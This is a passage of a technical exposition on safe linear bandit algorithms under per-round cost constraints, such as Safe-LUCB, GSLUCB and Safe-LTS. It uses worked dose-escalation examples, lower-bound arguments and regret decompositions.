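Amani and colleagues use a bound on the unknown parameter. In the simplest case of their model, the learner knows that the parameter's length is at most $S$, so the cost of $x$ is at most $S\|x\|$ and every action with $\|x\|\le b/S$ is safe. They also assume that the limit $b$ is positive and that the zero action lies in the interior of the action set, which ensures that the learner has some small actions to choose from. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, draws its first actions at random from the set of actions that the bound shows to be safe. They acknowledge that this set is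 smaller than the true safe set and call this "inevitable". Dragazis and Pacchiano also derive their small starting dose from such a bound.

Pacchiano and colleagues assume a known safe action $x_0$ with expected cost $c_0$ strictly below the limit $b$, and they describe knowing such an action as "absolutely necessary". The learner doesn't need to know $c_0$. It can play $x_0$ repeatedly until the average cost plus three error bars is below the limit, which gives an estimate good enough for the rest of the algorithm. The number of rounds this takes grows with the inverse square of the safety gap, $b-c_0$. With noise of scale 0.1, a run of 1,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, their bound is about 38 rounds for a gap of 0.3. For a gap of 0.03, it is almost 3,800 rounds, which is longer than the run.

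Knowing a safe action $x_0$ also gives the learner information about the parameter, because it rules out every $v$ with $v\cdot x_0>b$. Learners also need such information when costs are nonlinear. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), which searches for the best action with a probabilistic model of the unknown functions, assumes that the initial set of safe candidates is not empty. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the estimated safe set can be empty during a run, in which case the algorithm plays a conservative action guaranteed to be safe, with a small random component so that it still learns something.

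### Raising a dose in steps

Suppose a drug's expected toxicity is 0.8 times the dose and must not exceed 0.5, so every dose up to 0.625 is safe. The learner doesn't know the slope of 0.8. It knows only that the slope is between 0 and 2, and that toxicity readings have noise with standard deviation 0.1. At first it can guarantee safety only for doses up to $0.5/2=0.25$, because the slope could be 2.

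The learner therefore gives a dose of 0.25 to $n$ patients and divides their average toxicity by 0.25 to estimate the slope. Dividing by the dose also magnifies the noise, so the standard error of the estimate is $0.1/(0.25\sqrt n)=0.4/\sqrt n$. Suppose the estimate equals the real slope, 0.8, and the learner allows a margin of two standard errors on either side. It can approve any dose up to 0.5 divided by the highest slope in that range, and rule out any dose above 0.5 divided by the lowest.

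| Patients at dose 0.25 | Remaining slopes | Approved up to | Ruled out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 | none |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.417 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 64 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.714 |
| 576 | 0.767 to 0.833 | 0.6 | 0.652 |

After 16 patients, the learner still can't classify doses between 0.5 and 0.833. Some of these are safe, including the best one if benefit rises with the dose. The range narrows as data come in but never closes, because approving 0.625 itself would require a margin of zero, which no finite number of patients gives. A real algorithm would narrow the range more slowly than the table shows, because a margin of two standard errors is too small for a guarantee that holds in every round.

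As in the trial in the first section, smaller doses give less information per patient. At half the dose, the learner needs four times as many patients for the same precision. It would need 64 patients to approve 0.5 if it started from 0.125, and 400 if it started from 0.05. A low known safe dose therefore delays the learner as well as restricting it. The delay is shorter once the learner has approved a higher dose. Moving from the third row of the table to the fourth takes 48 more patients at 0.25, but only 12 at the newly approved dose of 0.5.

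Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, turn this procedure into an algorithm for comparing several drugs. Each drug has its own unknown slopes for benefit and toxicity and its own known safe starting dose. The aim is to find the drug with the greatest benefit at its highest safe dose. In each stage, the algorithm gives every remaining drug at its highest approved dose $x$, often enough that the average toxicity is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value. The error in the estimated slope $\hat a$ is then at most $\varepsilon/x$, and the next approved dose is

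$$x'=\frac{b}{\hat a+\varepsilon/x}.$$

This dose is safe because the denominator is at least as large as the real slope. The algorithm then halves $\varepsilon$ and repeats the stage.

The algorithm also calculates a dose above which each drug is certainly unsafe. It discards a drug whose highest estimated benefit at that dose is below another drug's lowest estimated benefit at an approved dose. It can therefore pick the best drug without finding the exact safety limit of every drug. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 drugs, it needed far fewer samples than two earlier algorithms, and none of the three gave an unsafe dose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier algorithms wasted samples finding the highest safe dose of inferior drugs.

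### Why a better algorithm would still have to be cautious

The dose example uses one particular margin, and a better method might approve the 0.5 dose with fewer than 16 patients. One can find out how many fewer by comparing two possible worlds in which the learner should act differently but sees similar data.

In the first world the slope is 0.8, so a dose of 0.5 has expected toxicity 0.4 and is safe. In the second the slope is just over 1.0, so the same dose has expected toxicity just over the limit and is unsafe. Assume the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1 and the drug's benefit is the same in both worlds, so the learner can distinguish them only by toxicity readings. The learner treats $n$ patients at 0.25 and then decides whether to give the next patient 0.5. Suppose we want the learner to give that dose with probability at most 0.01 in the second world and at least half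 the time in the first.

The proof starts by measuring how much one toxicity reading differs between the two worlds. The usual measure is relative entropy. If readings have density $p$ in the first world and $q$ in the second, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\mathbb E_p\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right],$$

the average logarithm of how many times likelier a reading is in the first world than in the second, when the readings really come from the first. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. For two normal distributions with means $m$ and $m'$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(m-m')^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At a dose of 0.25 the mean toxicities are 0.2 and just over 0.25, so each patient contributes $0.05^2/(2\times0.1^2)=0.125$.

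Over $n$ patients these contributions add up to $0.125n$, because the likelihood of all the readings is a product and its logarithm is a sum. The contributions still add if the learner adjusts its doses as it goes, because it follows the same rule in both worlds and the probabilities of its choices cancel in the likelihood ratio. The total is then the expected number of times the learner gives each dose, multiplied by the relative entropy of one reading at that dose and summed over all doses.

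The learner's decision depends only on these readings and perhaps on some random draws of its own. It therefore can't distinguish the worlds better than the readings do. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that it gives 0.5 in the first and second worlds. Then

$$0.125\,n\ \ge\ d(p_1,p_2),\qquad d(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function $d$ is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no outcomes, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Since $p_1$ must be at least 0.5 and $p_2$ at most 0.01, its smallest possible value is $d(0.5,0.01)\approx1.61$. Dividing by 0.125 gives 12.9, so the learner needs at least 13 patients.

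With fewer patients, no algorithm can achieve both aims. For example, after five patients, a learner that keeps its error in the second world to 1% can give the safe dose of 0.5 in the first world at most about 26% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues use the same tools to prove a lower bound on regret.

The minimum number of patients also depends on the starting dose, because each patient at dose $x$ contributes $2x^2$ to the relative entropy. At 0.125 the minimum is 52, and at a dose of zero no number of patients is enough. A learner that raised the dose gradually but kept it below 0.5 would need fewer patients, though still at least four. The required number rises steeply near the safety limit. Before giving 0.6, the learner has to rule out slopes just above 0.833, which takes at least 465 patients at 0.25.

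These numbers are minimums, and an algorithm may need many more patients. Even the best possible test with a fixed number of patients needs 22 to meet the two aims for a dose of 0.5. The confidence set from the first section, with $S=2$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.01$, needs 144 patients to approve that dose if the estimate is again 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the confidence set's guarantee holds in every round, whereas the minimum of 13 applies to a single decision. But the user chooses $\lambda$, and lowering it to 0.0001 reduces the 144 patients to 88. The proof shows that some caution is unavoidable, but not that any particular algorithm's margin is as small as possible.

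Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to find the best drug. It applies even to an algorithm that may give any safe dose without approving it first, because that algorithm doesn't know which doses are safe and still has to learn each drug's limit. When every drug becomes unsafe at a high enough dose, the main term in the bound for their cautious algorithm matches this lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. If two drugs are almost equally good, this term dominates, and having to approve each dose adds relatively little. But the bound for their algorithm also has a term of order $1/b^8$. When the limit $b$ is 0.3, this is over 15,000 before constants, so the result isn't very informative about small trials.

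### When testing one action says nothing about another

The dose example works because giving a patient 0.25 also provides information about 0.5. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the per-round constraint makes the problem impossible to solve in a classical bandit, where the actions, called arms, are unrelated. Playing the known safe arm doesn't show the learner whether any other arm is within the limit, and the learner can find out only by playing an arm that may exceed it.

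The two-world argument gives a short proof of this. Suppose a company's current notification strategy is safe and earns 0.3 per round, while an unrelated new strategy earns 0.8. In one world the new strategy is safe, and in the other it exceeds the safety limit. As long as the learner plays only the current strategy, the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the relative entropy between them is zero. The probability that the learner ever tries the new strategy must then be the same in both worlds, and it can be at most $\delta$ because the strategy is unsafe in one of them. With $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the learner never tries the new strategy, even in the world where it is safe. In that world, its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 475, and collecting more data on the current strategy doesn't help.

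The confidence set leads to the same result. For an arm the learner has never tried, the estimated cost stays at zero and the error bar never falls below $S$, the prior bound on the parameter's length. So if this bound doesn't show at the start that the arm is safe, the learner will never approve it. The learner can make progress under a weaker rule that limits only the average cost of a random choice between arms.

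*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) proves a similar result for a problem in which harm is part of the reward rather than a separate cost. In each round, the learner sees an input and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns zero and gives no information about what the policy would have earned. The policy does well on a familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

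Suppose that over $T$ rounds every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. The policy earns 1 per round in a good world and $1-LT$ per round in a bad one. The learner can't tell which world it is in until it first follows the policy, so the probability that it ever does so is the same in both. With $L=1$ and $T=100$, following the policy even once leads to a regret of at least 99 in the bad world, and always abstaining leads to a regret of 100 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret is at least 49.5 for any algorithm. This lower bound grows in proportion to $T$, so the average regret per round doesn't go to zero.

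This example shows that always having a safe option isn't enough. The learner also needs inputs on which it can test the policy without risking a catastrophe. For inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that follows the policy only in a trusted region around the familiar input, and they prove that its average regret per round goes to zero. Their limit on how fast rewards can change, like linearity in the dose example, lets the learner use results from one case to predict another.

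### How star-convexity makes progress possible

If a trial tests three drugs with unrelated toxicities, and each patient can receive either one drug at full dose or no drug, the learner faces the impossible problem again, with no treatment as the known safe action. If the trial also allows partial doses, the learner still can't learn about drug B from patients who take drug A, but it can give a small dose of B and use the result to decide whether a larger one is safe.

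The available actions now form three line segments that meet at zero. This set is star-convex around the known safe action $x_0$, meaning it contains the straight line from $x_0$ to each of its members. Every convex set that includes $x_0$ is also star-convex around it, but this set is not convex because a mixture of half a dose of A and half a dose of B isn't available. Pacchiano and colleagues assume star-convexity in their regret analysis for the per-round constraint. The set of available actions may change from round to round, as it would with a new patient each time, but it must always be star-convex around the same $x_0$.

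Suppose the learner would like to play $x$ but can't yet show that it is safe. It can instead go a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from $x_0$ and play $x_0+\gamma(x-x_0)$. Because cost is linear, the expected cost of this action is $(1-\gamma)c_0+\gamma\,a\cdot x$. Let $C_x$ be the highest cost of $x$ over all parameters in the confidence set. If $C_x$ is above the limit, the largest fraction that the learner can guarantee is

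$$\gamma=\frac{b-c_0}{C_x-c_0}.$$

In the dose example, the learner wants to give a dose of 0.625, and its known safe action is a dose of zero. At first, the highest possible toxicity of the 0.625 dose is 1.25, so $\gamma=0.5/1.25=0.4$ and the patient receives 0.25. After 16 patients, that dose's highest possible toxicity falls to 0.625, so $\gamma$ rises to 0.8 and the next patient can receive 0.5. These are the same doses as in the table.

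Every such step gives the learner information about $x$ itself, because $x_0$ has a known cost and the rest of the action points towards $x$. The error bar on the cost of $x$ therefore shrinks as the learner repeats these steps. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for the best safe action, with error bar $w$, the fraction is at least

$$\frac{b-c_0}{b-c_0+2w}.$$

As $w$ goes to zero, this fraction approaches 1. Linearity also means that if $x_0$ and $x$ are both within the limit, every action between them is too, because the cost changes at a constant rate from one to the other.

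This works only if the known safe action has a positive safety gap. If $c_0=b$, the formula gives $\gamma=0$ for any action the learner hasn't yet shown to be safe, so the learner can't move towards it. If the gap is 0.01 and the error bar is 0.1, the guaranteed fraction is only about 5%. The learner also learns little from a short step, for the same reason that it learns little from a small dose.

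Star-convexity is sufficient for this kind of progress in the linear model, but it isn't always necessary. If the only available doses were 0.25 and 0.6, the set would have a gap, yet 576 patients at 0.25 would still be enough to approve 0.6 by the standard used in the table. The learner needs a safe action whose results are informative about the action it wants to play. Star-convexity guarantees that such an action exists for every action in the set, provided that the known safe action has a positive safety gap.

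## Choosing actions from an estimated safe set

The learner must choose which action to play from its estimated safe set. Amani and colleagues show that if it simply applies the optimistic rule to the actions in the set, the set may stop growing before it includes the best action. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, therefore begins with a phase of random safe actions.

### Safe-LUCB step by step

In their model the learner minimises a loss. An action $x$ has expected loss $\mu\cdot x$ and expected cost $\mu\cdot Bx$, and the constraint is

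$$\mu\cdot Bx\le c .$$

The learner knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $c$ but not the vector $\mu$. (In the earlier notation, $B^{\top}\mu$ is the cost parameter $a$, and $c$ is the limit $b$.) After each action, it observes a noisy loss but not the cost.

The user chooses the length $T'$ of the first phase. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. In each of the first $T'$ rounds, draw an action at random from the starting set $\|Bx\|\le c/S$, play it and record the loss.
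2. In every later round, estimate $\mu$ by regularised least squares from all the actions and losses so far.
3. Build the confidence set, an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\mu$.
4. Keep only the actions $x$ for which $v\cdot Bx\le c$ for every $v$ in the confidence set.
5. Among all pairs of a remaining action $x$ and a candidate $v$, find the pair with the lowest loss $v\cdot x$. Play that $x$, record its loss and go back to step 2.

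The starting set in step 1 adapts the one from the previous section to a general matrix $B$, using the fact that the cost of $x$ is at most $S\|Bx\|$ if $\mu$ has length at most $S$. The learner can draw uniformly from this set. If $B$ is invertible, it can also pick a random unit vector $z$ and play a fixed multiple of $B^{-1}z$.

In steps 4 and 5, the learner is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about loss, and it may use a different candidate value of $\mu$ for each. It can therefore reject an action as unsafe under one value of $\mu$ even though the action looks attractive only under another. This matters in the simulation below.

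The user also has to supply $S$, $L$ (the maximum length of an action) and $R$ (the noise scale). A conference reviewer asked Amani and colleagues to list these inputs in the algorithm.

### The safety margin in closed form

Step 4 uses the closed form from the previous section, with $Bx$ in place of $x$. An action passes if

$$\hat\mu\cdot Bx+\beta\,\|Bx\|_{V^{-1}}\le c ,$$

where the second term is the safety margin. It shrinks only in directions that the learner has tried, because each action $x_s$ adds $(u\cdot x_s)^2$ to the testing recorded in $V$ for a direction $u$ of length 1. If every action so far has been perpendicular to $u$, then $\|u\|_{V^{-1}}$ still has its initial value of $1/\sqrt\lambda$, even after a million rounds.

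The margin for $x$ depends on the direction of $Bx$, however, and playing $x$ gives information about $\mu$ in the direction of $x$. These can be quite different. Take the matrix from the simulation below,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&1.8\\1.8&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the learner plays $(0.4,\,0)$ a thousand times with $\lambda=1$. It learns the first entry of $\mu$ very accurately. But the cost of this action is $0.24\mu_1+0.72\mu_2$, which depends mostly on the second entry, and the learner has no data on that. The factor $\|Bx\|_{V^{-1}}$ falls only from 0.76 to 0.72. With the simulation's settings and $S=1$, the radius $\beta$ grows by more than enough to cancel this, and the margin ends up slightly larger than before. If the learner could observe the cost of each action directly, the corresponding factor would be 0.03.

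### How long to explore

Amani and colleagues choose $T'$ so that the estimated safe set already includes the best action $x^*$ when the second phase begins. Let $\Delta=c-\mu\cdot Bx^*$ be the safety gap of $x^*$, and let $e$ be the safety margin for $x^*$. The estimate of $\mu\cdot Bx^*$ may be too high by as much as $e$, and the rule adds another $e$ before comparing the result with $c$, so $x^*$ is certain to pass if $2e\le\Delta$.

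The margin is at most $\beta_T\|B\|L/\sqrt m$, where $\|B\|$ is the largest factor by which $B$ can stretch a vector and $m$ is the amount of testing in the least tested direction. This is where the random actions help. Let $\lambda_-$ be the smallest average amount that one random action adds to $V$ in any direction. After enough random rounds, $m$ is at least $\lambda+\lambda_-T'/2$ with high probability. Solving $2e\le\Delta$ for $T'$ then gives

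$$T'\ \ge\ \frac{8L^2\|B\|^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda_-\Delta^2}-\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda_-} .$$

"Enough" means at least $(8L^2/\lambda_-)\log(d/\delta)$ rounds, and the learner uses the longer of the two lengths. Halving the safety gap quadruples the first term of the formula. A small starting set also lengthens the phase, because shorter random actions make $\lambda_-$ smaller.

Safe-LUCB draws actions from the same starting set throughout this phase. By halfway through, the data may well show that longer actions are safe too. Those actions would give more information per round, but the algorithm doesn't use them until the second phase.

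### A simulation in which optimism stalls

To test whether the first phase is necessary, Amani and colleagues simulated a problem with two-dimensional actions whose entries both lie between −1 and 1. They used the matrix $B$ above, $\mu=(0.9,\,0.044)$, $c=0.9$ and 100,000 rounds. Both entries of $\mu$ are positive, so the expected loss is lowest at the action $(-1,-1)$, where it equals −0.944.

This action is also very safe. $B^{\top}\mu$ is about $(0.62,\,1.64)$, so the expected cost of $(-1,-1)$ is about −2.26, which is 3.16 below the limit. The learner can't establish this in advance if it starts with only the bound $S=1$ on the length of $\mu$ (the actual length is 0.90). The vector $B(-1,-1)=(-2.4,-2.2)$ has length 3.26, so under that bound the cost could be as high as 3.26. The starting set therefore extends only to about $(-0.28,-0.28)$ in the direction of the best action.

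With 1,054 rounds of random exploration, the estimated safe set contained $(-1,-1)$ as soon as the second phase began. Without that exploration, the set still excluded $(-1,-1)$ after 50,000 rounds, and the regret was much higher.

Amani and colleagues attribute the failure to the smaller initial safe set. Comparing two perpendicular directions, $p=(-0.73,-0.69)$ and $q=(-0.69,\,0.73)$, shows why the set doesn't recover. The best action lies almost exactly along $p$. The matrix $B$ maps $p$ to $2.30p$ and $q$ to $-1.30q$. At the start, the learner's estimate of $\mu$ is zero and equally uncertain in every direction. If $w$ is the error bar on the loss of an action of length 1, an action of length $r$ along either direction could reduce the loss by $rw$, and under the optimistic rule the learner assumes that it will. But the action's highest possible cost is $2.30rw$ along $p$ and only $1.30rw$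 along $q$. With a cost limit of 0.9, the learner can therefore go far enough along $p$ for an optimistic gain of $0.9/2.30=0.39$, and far enough along $q$ for a gain of $0.9/1.30=0.69$. No mixture of the two directions reaches 0.69, so the learner plays an action along $q$.

Such an action gives no information about $p$. In the next round the estimate along $p$ is still zero, its error bar has not shrunk, and the best optimistic gain along $p$ is again 0.39. The limit still allows a gain of 0.69 along $q$, however much the learner has found out about $q$, so the learner chooses $q$ in every round. In the long run it plays close to $(-0.81,\,0.86)$, where the expected cost is at the limit and the expected loss is −0.69. Compared with the best action, it loses about 0.25 per round, or roughly 25,000 over the whole run.

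This calculation applies to the exact rule in step 5. The simulation used an approximation, described below, whose actions need not lie exactly along $q$, but it also stalled.

In principle, the learner could have solved this problem by considering the loss and the cost together. Along $p$, the cost is 2.30 times the loss, so any action that reduces the loss also reduces the cost. Safe-LUCB can't use this for safety because, before it plays a long action along $p$, it has to rule out every value of $\mu$ that would make the action unsafe. It could rule them out with short actions along $p$, which are safe, but the optimistic rule never selects them. Random exploration does, since almost every random action has some component along $p$.

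The learner probably needed far fewer than 1,054 rounds. With $S=1$ and an accurate estimate of $\mu$, a rough calculation suggests that 60 to 130 random rounds would have been enough for the set to include $(-1,-1)$, depending on how the learner draws its actions. The formula for $T'$ gives a larger number because it has to cover unlucky draws and the worst possible direction. The reviewer quoted above also doubted whether such lengths are practical, because they depend on quantities that may be hard to compute.

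The stall also depends on $B$. If $B$ stretched $q$ more than $p$, the optimistic rule would test $p$ first and find the best action without a random phase.

### GSLUCB and an unknown safety gap

The formula for $T'$ requires the safety gap of the best action, which the learner usually doesn't know. If the learner cautiously assumes a gap of zero, Amani and colleagues prescribe a phase of random actions whose length grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the two-dimensional problem with $S=1$, this phase lasts more than 12,000 rounds, compared with the 1,054 they used when the gap was known.

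Their alternative, GSLUCB (generalized safe linear upper confidence bound), estimates when to end the random phase while that phase is running. Each candidate $v$ in the current confidence set has a gap, which is how far below the limit the cost of the best safe action would be if $v$ were the real parameter. The smallest of these gaps, $\Delta_t$, is no larger than the real gap if the confidence set contains $\mu$. GSLUCB calculates $T'$ from $\Delta_t$ and stops exploring once it has completed that many rounds. At first $\Delta_t$ is often zero, so the planned phase has its maximum length. As the confidence set shrinks, $\Delta_t$ can rise, which shortens the planned phase.

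Computing $\Delta_t$ is difficult in general. Amani and colleagues leave the general case to future work but give a method for a finite list of actions, or arms. For each arm, the method considers only candidates under which that arm is safe. It then finds the other arms that are safe under all of those candidates, and discards any candidate under which one of these other arms has a lower loss. The smallest gap among the remaining candidates is the bound for that arm, and the lowest bound over all arms serves as $\Delta_t$.

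The experiment used 15 arms, each a vector of four numbers. Five were drawn from the starting set and the other ten from the ball of radius 1. The vector $\mu$ had length 1 and a random direction, and $B$ and $c$ were also random. All the arms share the same four unknown numbers, so five random safe arms normally provide information about the other ten. Exploration can therefore work here even though the set of arms isn't star-convex.

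Averaged over 20 random problems, GSLUCB had much lower regret per round than Safe-LUCB with the worst-case exploration phase, and it came close to a version of Safe-LUCB given the real gap. But 20 problems is a small sample, and the test favors GSLUCB because the best of 15 random arms almost never lies exactly at the limit. When the best action is at the limit, as the best dose often is in a drug trial, the real gap is zero. A valid $\Delta_t$ then can't rise above zero, so GSLUCB explores for as long as the worst-case version does.

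### Why the choice is hard to compute

In closed form, step 5 of Safe-LUCB is

$$\min_x\ \hat\mu\cdot x-\beta\|x\|_{V^{-1}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\mu\cdot Bx+\beta\|Bx\|_{V^{-1}}\le c .$$

The constraint requires a linear function plus a norm to stay below a number, so the permitted actions form a convex set if the original action set is convex. The difficulty comes from the objective, which subtracts a norm and is therefore concave. A concave function can have many separate local minima at the edges of a set. In the first round of the two-dimensional problem, for example, the estimate is zero and the learner looks for the longest permitted action. There are two, at opposite ends of an ellipse, and a search that moves downhill from one side never finds the other. With many dimensions, the number of candidates can grow exponentially. According to Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in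 *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, exact selection is NP-hard for most optimistic methods of this kind, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

Amani and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ellipsoid with a slightly larger set that has corners,

$$\|V^{1/2}(v-\hat\mu)\|_1\le\beta\sqrt d ,$$

where the 1-norm adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The 1-norm of a vector is at most $\sqrt d$ times its ordinary length, so this set contains the whole ellipsoid, and hence the real $\mu$ with at least the same probability. In two dimensions it is a stretched diamond with four corners, and in $d$ dimensions it has $2d$.

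For a fixed candidate $v$, finding the permitted action with the lowest loss is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly. This minimum loss is concave in $v$ because it is the lowest of many linear functions, so it is smallest at a corner of the set of candidates. The learner therefore solves one convex problem for each of the $2d$ corners, or eight per round when actions have four dimensions, and plays the action with the lowest loss.

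Using the larger set adds uncertainty, because the algorithm also multiplies its safety margin by $\sqrt d$. With $d=4$, the margin doubles, and the learner takes longer to approve good actions. The larger margin isn't needed for tractability, since the safety constraint was already convex. The learner could use the original ellipsoid to check safety and the larger set only to choose optimistically.

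### Safe Linear Thompson Sampling

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) adds randomness to every choice instead of exploring randomly in a separate phase. It uses the earlier model, with separate parameters $\theta$ and $a$ and noisy readings of both reward and cost. The known safe action is zero.

In each round, their algorithm, Safe-LTS, estimates both parameters and builds the estimated safe set exactly as before, with the full margin. It then draws a random vector $\eta$ and forms

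$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta+\beta V^{-1/2}\eta .$$

The learner plays the action in the estimated safe set that has the highest reward under $\tilde\theta$. Only the reward estimate is random, so an unlucky draw can lead to a low-reward action but not to one outside the estimated safe set. The objective is linear in the action, so the learner solves one convex problem per round instead of $2d$.

The matrix $V^{-1/2}$ makes the noise largest in the directions with the least data. Sometimes the draw makes an untested direction look very rewarding, and the learner goes as far in that direction as the safety margin allows. It then receives readings of both cost and reward, so the margin in that direction shrinks and the learner can go further next time.

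The stalled example shows how this differs from optimism. There, the optimistic rule values the untested direction $p$ at exactly one error bar, and $p$ would become the better choice only at a value above $2.30/1.30=1.77$ error bars. A random draw can exceed that. With normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is one error bar, the sampled value is larger than 1.77 error bars, in one direction or the other, in about 8% of rounds. The learner would soon test $p$. (This is an illustration only, as the proof for Safe-LTS doesn't cover a shared parameter with that particular $B$.)

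Safe-LTS needs more noise than ordinary Thompson sampling. The standard analysis requires that, with some fixed probability in each round, the chosen action looks at least as good under $\tilde\theta$ as the best action really is. Without a safety limit, the learner can always choose $x^*$ itself, so the noise only has to make up for the error in the estimate. Under a limit, $x^*$ may be outside the estimated safe set, so the proof uses a shortened action $\alpha x^*$, as in the previous section. With zero as the known safe action, the guaranteed fraction is $\alpha=b/(b+2w)$, where $w=\beta\|x^*\|_{V^{-1}}$ is the error bar on the cost of $x^*$. Since the shorter action earns only a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward, the noise has to exaggerate the reward enough to compensate. Measured in units of $w$, it must supply 1 for the estimation error and up to $2LS/b$ for the shorter action. The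 requirement is therefore that, for every direction $u$ of length 1,

$$\Pr\left(u\cdot\eta\ \ge\ 1+\frac{2LS}{b}\right)\ge p$$

for some fixed probability $p>0$. Normal noise with standard deviation $1+2LS/b$ satisfies this with $p\approx0.16$, so the draw is optimistic enough in about one round out of six.

The extra noise can be large. In one experiment, Moradipari and colleagues set $L=S=\sqrt2$ and lowered the limit from 1 to 0.7, which raises the required standard deviation from 5 to 6.7. Regret over 1,000 rounds rose as the limit fell. They note that this much noise is needed only in the early rounds, when the estimated safe set is small. A variant that steadily reduces the noise to zero by the end of the run did better in simulation, though they have no proof for it.

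### How well random sampling works

Most of their other simulations use 10,000 rounds and the same square of actions as the example above. Over 30 random problems, they compared Safe-LTS with Safe-LUCB and with a naive version that has no exploration phase. Safe-LTS performed better, and its results varied much less from problem to problem. The naive version generally did poorly. Plots for one problem show the estimated safe set expanding gradually under Safe-LTS, without any rounds reserved for exploration.

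It is less clear whether this is due to randomness or just to greater exploration of untested directions. Moradipari and colleagues also tried an optimistic learner whose reward confidence set they enlarged by the same factor, $1+2LS/b$. It beat Safe-LTS on many random problems, but on one problem with a very low limit of 0.0615, its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. They take this as evidence that randomness is crucial. However, Hutchinson and colleagues describe later optimistic algorithms that enlarge the reward confidence set by a fixed constant and do have regret guarantees. Together, these results suggest that plain optimism explores too little and that either random sampling or extra optimism can correct this.

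Hutchinson and colleagues propose a third approach, an algorithm called ROFUL. It first considers every action that might be safe, meaning that its estimated cost *minus* the margin is within the limit, and picks the most optimistic one. It then keeps that action's direction but shortens the action until its estimated cost plus the margin is within the limit. The stall occurred because a large margin in an untested direction made the learner prefer a different direction, whereas in ROFUL it only shortens the step. Their simulations suggest that ROFUL does better than a fixed enlargement when the limit isn't very restrictive. However, ROFUL is hard to compute exactly because the set of possibly safe actions isn't convex.

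Gangrade and Saligrama combine this shortening step with random sampling in an algorithm called S-COLTS. It adds noise to both the reward and cost estimates, then finds the best action as if the noisy values were correct. This optimization problem has only linear constraints, apart from any that define the action set, so it is faster to solve than the one in Safe-LTS. The resulting action may be unsafe, so the learner moves it towards a known safe action until it passes the usual test with the full margin, which requires a one-dimensional search.

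S-COLTS adds random noise to its reward and cost estimates. If the noise were independent for each limit, any one limit could exclude a good action, and in simple experiments the share of useful draws fell as the number of limits rose. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore draw a single random vector, add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from every cost estimate. A draw that makes the best action look more rewarding then also makes it look safer under all the limits.

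## How much reward caution costs

The drug in the dose-raising example has an expected toxicity of 0.8 times the dose. The toxicity limit is 0.5, and readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the learner knows that the benefit equals the dose. All of its regret then comes from caution about toxicity.

The best dose is 0.625. After $n$ patients at doses near this, the estimated slope has a standard error of about $0.16/\sqrt n$. A learner that allows a margin of two standard errors therefore gives a dose about $0.25/\sqrt n$ too low. Over $T$ patients, these shortfalls add up to about $0.5\sqrt T$, which is 50 for 10,000 patients and 500 for a million.

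When there are several drugs, the learner loses reward both because it is cautious and because it is unsure which drug works best. To measure the loss from caution in general, one has to separate the two.

### Splitting one round's regret

Amani and colleagues do this for Safe-LUCB, the algorithm that explores at random first and then chooses optimistically from the estimated safe set. In their model the learner minimises an expected loss $\mu\cdot x$, and the cost $\mu\cdot Bx$ must not exceed $c$. In each round of the second phase, the learner picks an action $x_t$ together with the candidate $\tilde\mu$ that makes it look best. The regret of the round is

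$$\mu\cdot x_t-\mu\cdot x^*=\underbrace{(\mu\cdot x_t-\tilde\mu\cdot x_t)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(\tilde\mu\cdot x_t-\mu\cdot x^*)}_{\text{regret of safety}} .$$

Suppose the best safe action has an expected loss of −0.9. The learner picks an action with a predicted loss of −0.7 and an actual expected loss of −0.6. The regret is 0.3, of which 0.1 is estimation error and 0.2 is regret of safety.

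The estimation error is the same as in an ordinary linear bandit, and its sum over all rounds grows like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The regret of safety is zero or negative in an ordinary bandit, because the optimistic learner can always choose $x^*$. Under a safety limit, $x^*$ may lie outside the estimated safe set, and then the lowest predicted loss in that set can be higher than the loss of $x^*$.

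### Shrinking the best action until it fits

To bound the regret of safety, Amani and colleagues look for an action that is certainly in the estimated safe set and not much worse than $x^*$. They use $\alpha x^*$, a shortened version of $x^*$.

As in the previous section, let $e$ be the safety margin for $x^*$. The cost that the learner compares with the limit is then at most $\mu\cdot Bx^*+2e$. Multiplying the action by $\alpha$ multiplies all of this by $\alpha$, so the shortened action is sure to pass the test if

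$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\mu\cdot Bx^*+2e}\right)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{c-\Delta+2e}\right),$$

where $\Delta=c-\mu\cdot Bx^*$ is the safety gap of the best action. The learner could have chosen $\alpha x^*$ and paired it with $\mu$, so its optimistic prediction is at least as good as $\alpha\,\mu\cdot x^*$. The regret of safety is then at most $(1-\alpha)|\mu\cdot x^*|$, and at most $1-\alpha$ when losses lie between −1 and 1. The learner never has to play $\alpha x^*$ for this argument to work.

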